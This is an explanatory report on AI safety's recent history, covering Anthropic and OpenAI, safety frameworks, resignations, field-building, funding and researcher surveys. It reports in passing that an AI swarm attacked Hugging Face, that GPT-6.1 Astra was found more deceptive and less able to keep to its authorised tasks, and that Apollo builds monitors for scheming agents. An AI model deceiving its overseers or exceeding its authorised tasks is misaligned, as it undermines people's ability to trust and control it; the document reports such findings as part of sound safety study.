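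Amodei has denied the common claim that the founders left OpenAI because they objected to Microsoft's investment. He said in 2024 that it is more productive to build your own vision with people you trust than to argue with somebody else's. He was harsher in that Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), where he gave distrust and dishonesty as his reasons for leaving. By then he was the head of OpenAI's main rival, so this is one side's account.

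Anthropic's early funding came largely from people who were already concerned about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and the best-known donor in effective altruism, led the next round of $580 million in April 2022. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion in 2024.

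Personal ties to effective altruism were close as well. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano advised the foundation and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists or knew people who were. Anthropic also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, to choose part of its board. Some of the trust's first members were effective altruists, including Zach Robinson, who was running one of the movement's main charities.

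Dario and Daniela Amodei distance themselves from the effective altruism label. Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term, and thought it a bit outdated. Readers who knew she was married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, found this hard to believe. It may be true in that neither of the Amodeis considers the movement an identity, but people from the movement supplied much of Anthropic's early money and staff, and any company would have had a reason to play that down after Bankman-Fried's conviction.

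### The case for building it, and against

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why people who fear a technology would start a company to build it. Amodei argues that developers can change the odds of disaster through how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful and successful company can therefore reduce the risk from everyone's models by publishing safety methods for others to copy and by making rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

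Amodei describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also argues that if careful companies stopped, the technology would end up in the hands of authoritarian states, and people would lose its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published two months earlier, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

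The main reply is that the company speeds up the race, and that anybody can use the same reasoning. Altman wanted to start OpenAI in 2015 because he didn't trust Google to win the race. Anthropic's founders started it because they didn't trust OpenAI, and each new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

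Anthropic's behaviour has changed with its position. It finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research instead of releasing it, and in early 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Yet in a pitch to investors that leaked a month later, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. By September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the danger of a race to the bottom but that companies should not police themselves.

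Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company could manage alignment if the problem mostly takes care and good operations. If alignment is much harder than that, he thinks Anthropic would fail despite its care, and would have helped bring the failure about sooner. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

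### Why OpenAI's board removed Altman

OpenAI's founders had given a nonprofit board control of the company so that the board could put safety before profit. On 17 November 2023 the board used that power to remove Altman, and explained only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned in under a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

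Later evidence suggests that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman mainly because of distrust. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the removal arose from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. At the time, many observers assumed that safety campaigners had tried to stop a dangerous project. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and rumours spread of an alarming breakthrough.

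Toner gave the former board's side on a podcast that May. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that after she co-wrote a paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to get her off the board. She also said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in 2025, he confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also recalled that the board had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

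Safety played a part in the board's decision, because directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, but the board wasn't reacting to one frightening model. The crisis also showed the limits of the board's power. It could legally remove Altman, but most staff were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Microsoft had offered to hire everyone. After that, few people could have believed the board would ever halt a profitable product.

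### Superalignment and the people who left

Four months before the crisis, Sutskever and Leike, who had moved to OpenAI in 2021, started the Superalignment team. They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then have many copies of it work out how to align successors whose answers people could no longer judge. OpenAI gave them four years and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to July 2023.

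The team's best-known experiment, published as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tested what happens when a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The team used a model of about GPT-2's ability to label examples for a set of language tasks, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, and with a method that encouraged it to favor its own confident answers, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5. This gave some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, although GPT-4 still fell well short of its full ability, and a weak model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

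Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never come close to supplying the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The promise was for a fifth of the computing power the company had in mid-2023, so it became a smaller share of the total each time OpenAI bought more chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026) says in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that 6.1 million people saw the post, which assumes that each view came from a different person. OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other groups.

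Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped them and let former staff keep their shares. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI had left. Many of those who left OpenAI over safety went to Anthropic, which fits Amodei's account of recruitment, but their departures also left fewer people inside OpenAI to object.

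### Written limits and their loosening

Anthropic published the first detailed safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could, for example, substantially help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic promised to pause unless it had stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. This sequence is probably the best evidence for a race to the top. The policies also affected decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help amateurs build biological weapons.

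The companies had written these rules themselves and could change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. Kaplan told TIME, as quoted by Daily AI Bites, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

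That prediction may well be correct. But competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to stop matters only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. The same month, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

### From the Hugging Face attack to a resignation

By OpenAI's account, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led it to pause some frontier training for two weeks, including some of the training for Astra, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems and strengthened its alignment training. Anthropic, usually seen as the more cautious company, carried on. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its own measures were solid enough and that it didn't need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

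OpenAI then released Astra in September, after delaying it for more tests. It was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains this level as the potential ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

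On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In 2016 a finding like that would have gone into a research paper, but this one led a company to cancel a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

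Between those two events, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, worked to make models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In his account, Anthropic's staff had internalized them, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

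His complaint was mostly about the pressure on the companies. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected anyone under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he never claimed the safety work was fake, only that it wasn't adequate to the pressure around it.

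People had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In the rest of the reply, which Stanciuc quotes, he gave Anthropic credit for its efforts but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

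Some reports combined the two men's statements. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with the danger that AI could destroy humanity "this decade", which was Coxon's timing. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. He also said that the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence that might come from AI systems building ever more capable successors. His figure is a personal estimate, not an experimental result. There are separate questions about how many of his colleagues would give a similar estimate and whether such warnings are sincere. His remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence because it concerns work he leads.

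Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a thread whose text The Code preserved that researchers can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align current ones. OpenAI's Superalignment team had started from much the same idea three years earlier. For the plan to work, the first AI in the chain has to be trustworthy, and if it is subtly misaligned, people may not be able to tell from the successors it trains. The argument for the plan is that AI already does a growing share of AI research, and alignment would fall behind if only people worked on it.

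Anthropic's official response did not dispute the danger. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the benefits and risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy, and said the industry should find a lawful and verifiable way to jointly pace the release of powerful models.

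Amodei went further, telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, he wrote that AI was now speeding up AI development, and that a more capable swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and called on governments and other companies to coordinate the rest.

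*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares the two texts and shows that Amodei agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, and objected to private companies making such decisions alone. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". From this, paddo concludes that the company restated the argument Coxon had resigned over. That is a little unfair to Amodei's essay, since outside evaluators could report a broken promise that the public would otherwise never hear about, though they would have no power to stop anything.

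On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, without waiting for its competitors, so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was at least part of what it had called pointless in February. The pause costs the company sales and keeps new models away from criminals. It does less to reduce the danger that Hubinger described, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. In an accompanying essay, Amodei proposed legal limits on the speed of such self-improvement, and repeated that he considers a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable".

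## How are people recruited into the field, and who pays?

In 2010, someone who wanted to work full time on AI existential risk had few options beyond the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Today, newcomers can take a free course, choose among more than a dozen training programmes and search a specialised job board. People in the field call the work of creating these routes "field-building", and a few wealthy donors have paid for most of it.

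Shazeda Ahmed, who researches technology and politics, studied field-building as an outsider. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a close-knit group of people at AI events who shared these concerns. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who also backed Anthropic, began to fund them through the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to understand what the money would do for a community already well placed to have influence.

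*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) concludes that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues from Princeton CITP, a research centre on technology policy, started with the Future Fund and then examined four places where this community finds members and produces knowledge.

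Much of the recruiting happens through web forums and careers advice. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, tells readers to look for problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Its job board lists openings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and in the British government. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that AI safety had received so much money that nobody could call it neglected any more.

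Donors have also funded forecasting. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a small effective altruist grantmaker, paid $200,000 towards forecasting tournaments on existential risk, and another donor added $372,000, as Bergal reported in *July 2021*. Ahmed worries that the community has its own forecasters and pollsters, whose statistics then reach journalists and policymakers. She also worries about research papers, because authors often post them on the forums without peer review, and others build on them very quickly because they think the problem is urgent.

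The community was at its most open in its prize competitions, but that openness had limits. In 2022 the Future Fund published its own probabilities, including a 15% chance that, if AGI were developed by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%. Its willingness to pay for a lower estimate suggests that it wanted more than agreement. But it asked entrants to post on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, so sceptics had to make their case on the community's own websites.

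Bankman-Fried funded causes that effective altruists recommended, so starting from his grants was likely to make the grantees look like a single community. Ahmed's own encounters suggest looser ties. Some people wearing effective altruist merchandise told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community. Some computer science professors used money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of teaching for a semester, and thought of it as a grant like any other.

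### From a reading group to a job

Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student curious about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading papers about making them safer. Since 2022, training organisations have added several steps between the campus group and the job.

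The usual next step is an online course, and the largest provider is BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people took its first AI safety course in 2022, and the organization trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 the total had passed 10,000. The courses are free. BlueDot has raised $71 million and has given $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects.

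Short bootcamps and research fellowships come next. ML4Good (2026) runs camps for about 20 people at a time and looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course or attending events with a university group. The best-known fellowship is MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for about twelve weeks, either online or in Berkeley or London. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power, plus housing and meals. The mentors came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government's institute and various nonprofits.

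MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes how it chose that summer's fellows:

| Stage | People left | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored well enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

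A language model also scored the applicants who passed the first screening, and those scores eliminated most of them. Mentors made the final selection, so the AI company staff among them help decide who gets trained in AI safety.

Other programmes are even harder to enter. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%, but still expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026.

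By MATS's own figures, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded a safety organisation or research team. In the 2024 survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon later resigned from the same kind of work. These cases show that safety training can lead to capabilities work, but three people are too few to show that it is a regular source of staff for the AI race.

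The field also recruits people to recruit others. *Now what?*, an essay by someone involved in field-building, jokes about the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. It concedes that the field could use more workers, but points out that nobody would do the research if everybody reasoned this way.

### Do the programmes work?

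AI safety talent programmes may work, but their published figures can't show that they do. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes. None had published a comparison between the people it trained and similar people it hadn't, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

| Programme | Published claim | What Thomas-Walters found behind it |
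|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months | No definition of such a role, and no method |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have worked in AI safety or security | The figure appears only in recruitment posts |
| Talos | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) | The figure appears only in an appeal for donations |
| MATS | 78% of respondents say a publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without it | A published report, but only 46% of alumni answered the survey |

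A programme could have a high placement rate simply because it picks people who would have found such jobs anyway. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field by another route. And if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good, the programme has changed who got the job without adding to the field.

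The programmes already score their applicants and turn most of them away, so they could easily test their effect on careers by comparing people who just got in with people who just missed. The two groups should be about equally able, particularly as early judgments of promise are unreliable. When a researcher looked back at ratings of 60 junior colleagues, the two who had done best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If many more of the admitted group were working on AI safety eighteen months later, the programme would deserve some of the credit.

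Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied in the comments that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including those who would have arrived eventually. He quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. A commenter who knew how global health charities evaluate their work suggested admitting some of the best applicants at random for one round. Kidd thought this would be too great a sacrifice, because AGI may be only a few years away and every cohort matters. His argument is reasonable if his timeline is right, but it doesn't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which would delay nobody.

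### From sceptic to main funder

The field's largest funder came out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, posted a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. He didn't want GiveWell's donors to support it. He thought that if the institute ever built an AI that pursued what its designers believed was a Friendly goal, the result would be extremely dangerous, because a single mistake in the goal could be fatal and nobody could be sure there were none.

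Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool works like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it, whereas an agent acts on its own conclusions. He suggested that even very powerful AI might remain a tool. He also criticised the organisation for having few achievements or endorsements from experts, and thought its staff had an unjustified belief in their own rationality. The critique became one of the most upvoted posts in LessWrong's history.

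By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind, and he explained why in two essays. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts had good arguments against the danger but hadn't bothered to state them, and he thought the tool idea was probably one of those arguments. After getting to know AI researchers, seeing how they received Bostrom's book, and hearing reports from the Puerto Rico conference, he no longer believed they had a strong rebuttal. He also saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within twenty years as much as the industrial revolution had. Very few donors were paying for work on the risks, so he thought money could achieve more there than in most other causes.

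By then Karnofsky had a great deal of money to direct. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In March of that year it had announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years, with a disclosure about its leaders' shared house. Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. He left the board in 2021, the same year that Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it. In a sense, then, the influence that the grant helped to secure lasted until the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Critics of the grant within effective altruism said it had helped a company that was speeding up AI development.

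For most of 2022 the FTX Future Fund rivalled Open Philanthropy as a funder. It launched that February and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. By September it had reported more than $160 million in grants and investments for AI safety and other causes. When Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November, the fund's whole staff resigned and wrote that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the main effective altruism organisations, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million.

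The $500,000 prizes were lost too. Open Philanthropy announced a smaller contest so that people's work on their entries wouldn't go to waste, and eventually received 135 submissions. The contest was small compared with the grants that had disappeared, and it left the field again dependent on one organisation for its ideas as well as most of its budget.

### How much money there is now

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying the new name signaled that it wanted to work with more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes since 2014. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in his annual letter that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. So roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

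Only part of this goes to AI. For technical AI safety, security and field-building, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone |

In one month of 2026, Coefficient committed as much as in all of 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* estimates that training a single frontier model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made roughly $400 billion of capital investments that year, much of it in data centres for AI. Coefficient's 2025 total was less than 0.1 per cent of that.

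The comparison is inexact because data centres also run email and online shops, and Coefficient's figure leaves out other donors, governments and what the companies spend on their own safety teams. But no reasonable correction would close such a large gap. Whether the field is still "neglected" depends on the comparison, since it has a lot of money for a small research field but very little next to the industry it is trying to make safe.

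*Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, lists four funders: Coefficient; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money; the Cooperative AI Foundation; and the British government's institute. The AI companies also gave a little over $5 million to a group of 11 projects through a joint fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Apollo also tests the companies' models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

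### How many people work on it?

Nobody keeps a register of people who work in the field, but a widely used count from September 2025 put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. The count covers organisations found with Google and an AI research tool, and its figures for safety staff are estimates made after visiting each organisation's website. The technical list has 70 organisations, from the British government's AI Security Institute, with an estimated 50 people, to several one-person projects. A second list has 45 groups that work on policy, research or advocacy. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated number of technical workers grew from 300 to 600, and the number of other workers grew from 100 to 500.

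People who worked at some of these organisations soon found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 people, thought 18 was closer, and said the count also missed Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40. The list also includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, where Ahmed once held a position and which focuses on the harms and corporate power of present AI. The field has clearly grown, but the fivefold rise outside technical work depends a good deal on who is counted.

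In an October 2026 interview, Dewi Erwan, the head of BlueDot Impact, said that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. This is a rough estimate, and "making AI go well" is a broad description. If his figure and Żurek's figure for fellowships are both right, about as many people will finish a fellowship in 2026 as work in the entire field, though some will presumably go from one fellowship to the next. Żurek thinks the real shortage is of experienced people, such as senior mentors, managers and grantmakers, whom a twelve-week programme can't produce.

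### Living and working together

Much of this small field is based around San Francisco and Berkeley, with London as its other centre. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. In Berkeley, several research groups share an office called Constellation, which also runs a fellowship. The organisation behind LessWrong turned a former inn nearby into a conference venue, Lighthaven, where rationalists, effective altruists and company researchers meet at weekend events. Many of them also live in shared houses, because rents are high and because people who expect the world to change completely within a few years often like living with others who don't find that strange.

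Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reports that nearly every safety researcher in the area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. METR, which tests the labs' models, has such ties. It started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. By the time of the article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. METR had also hired people from Coefficient and the labs.

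None of that is improper in itself. Academics marry one another too, and a field that had only a few dozen members for years was bound to be close-knit. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for his own team, told Transformer that taking on somebody he already knows is easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. But these close ties put outsiders at a disadvantage, along with anyone inside the field who needs to complain.

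In February 2023 TIME reported that several women in effective altruism had alleged sexual harassment and abuse, and a month later Bloomberg published similar accounts from Bay Area rationalists. Some women said that others in the community had played down their complaints. Misconduct would be harder to report there because a man who influences grants and jobs may also be a woman's housemate or a friend of her landlord, so reporting him could put both her work and her home at risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which has staff to deal with such complaints, replied that it had already acted on a number of the cases. The articles don't establish whether misconduct is more common in these communities than in other young, mostly male fields.

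### Is the field too closed?

The charge of insularity is partly about money and partly about knowledge. The financial overlaps are easy to document because the people involved often disclose them. When Asya Bergal reported on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in 2021, she noted that Open Philanthropy employed her. Later that year the fund gave about $2.1 million to 34 recipients. Two working safety researchers, Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, wrote its December 2021 report with Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. Grantmakers told one another about conflicts of interest, and the others decided whether the person with the conflict should abstain, a procedure that one grantmaker called relatively informal. Transformer, which published this criticism of the field's narrow funding, discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

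A dominant funder can steer research without meaning to. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them created a misguided enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established conferences and reinvent old methods.

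A more serious criticism concerns the reliability of the research. A group of researchers quoted by Transformer compares studies of "scheming" AI with experiments from fifty years ago in which scientists persuaded themselves that apes had learned human language. The group thinks the problem is that most safety researchers are sincerely worried, and worried people may read too much into odd behaviour, especially if their colleagues all expect the same thing.

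*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for outside checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie was the only coder for this pilot sample, and calculates that the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%. He didn't code a matching set of ordinary AI papers, so the result is a criticism of alignment research but not evidence that it is worse than other AI research.

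Researchers defend publishing online mainly by saying it is faster. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is very long when a new model may replace the one in the paper. Most machine learning researchers, not just those in AI safety, post papers before review, and overworked reviewers have begun using ChatGPT to review papers for them.

Safety researchers increasingly publish in peer-reviewed venues. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the 2022 InstructGPT paper both passed review at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In January 2026, Nature published an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who once found the field's recruiters about as unappealing as people trying to convert her to their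 religion, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Peer review can also take place within a small group, however. The journal issue that carried Ahmed's study collected critical papers that had struggled to find a publisher, and its editor told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work.

The field is also more divided than "groupthink" suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how they expected AI to develop, what could prevent a catastrophe and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer told them to give their own views instead of deferring to others, and they disagreed more than an outsider might expect. But people who disagree about how to prevent a catastrophe can still all assume that one is likely enough to spend their careers on, and anyone who doubted that was unlikely to be interviewed.

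The most practical remedy is for an outsider to check the results. Kidd says that Coefficient has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it has never published those investigations. One reader asked it to, since even an interested party's calculations would be better than nothing. Kidd would like a "GiveWell for AI safety", an independent body that judges which organisations achieve anything. He wrote that he would fund it if MATS were not one of the organisations it would have to judge.

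## How many people in AI share the concern, and where do they disagree?

The evidence for how common the concern is outside the field of AI safety comes from surveys, signed statements and individual declarations. Surveys reach researchers who would never speak up in public, but most of the people invited don't reply. A signed statement shows who was willing to back a text, but nobody counts the people who read it and declined. Declarations like Jacob Coxon's resignation posts explain one person's reasons but don't show how many colleagues share them.

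### What researchers say in surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The first, in 2016, went to 1,634 people who, according to Critch and Krueger, had published at a leading machine learning conference the year before. About a fifth replied. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, when 738 people responded (17% of those contacted), and in October 2023, when 2,778 did (15%). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

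Each time, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5% in all three surveys. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers now expected such machines sooner, with an even chance by 2047 instead of 2060, but they hadn't become more pessimistic about the result. The mean answer for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

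In 2023, respondents also each received one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares these three questions with the one about outcomes.

| What the 2023 survey asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
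| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
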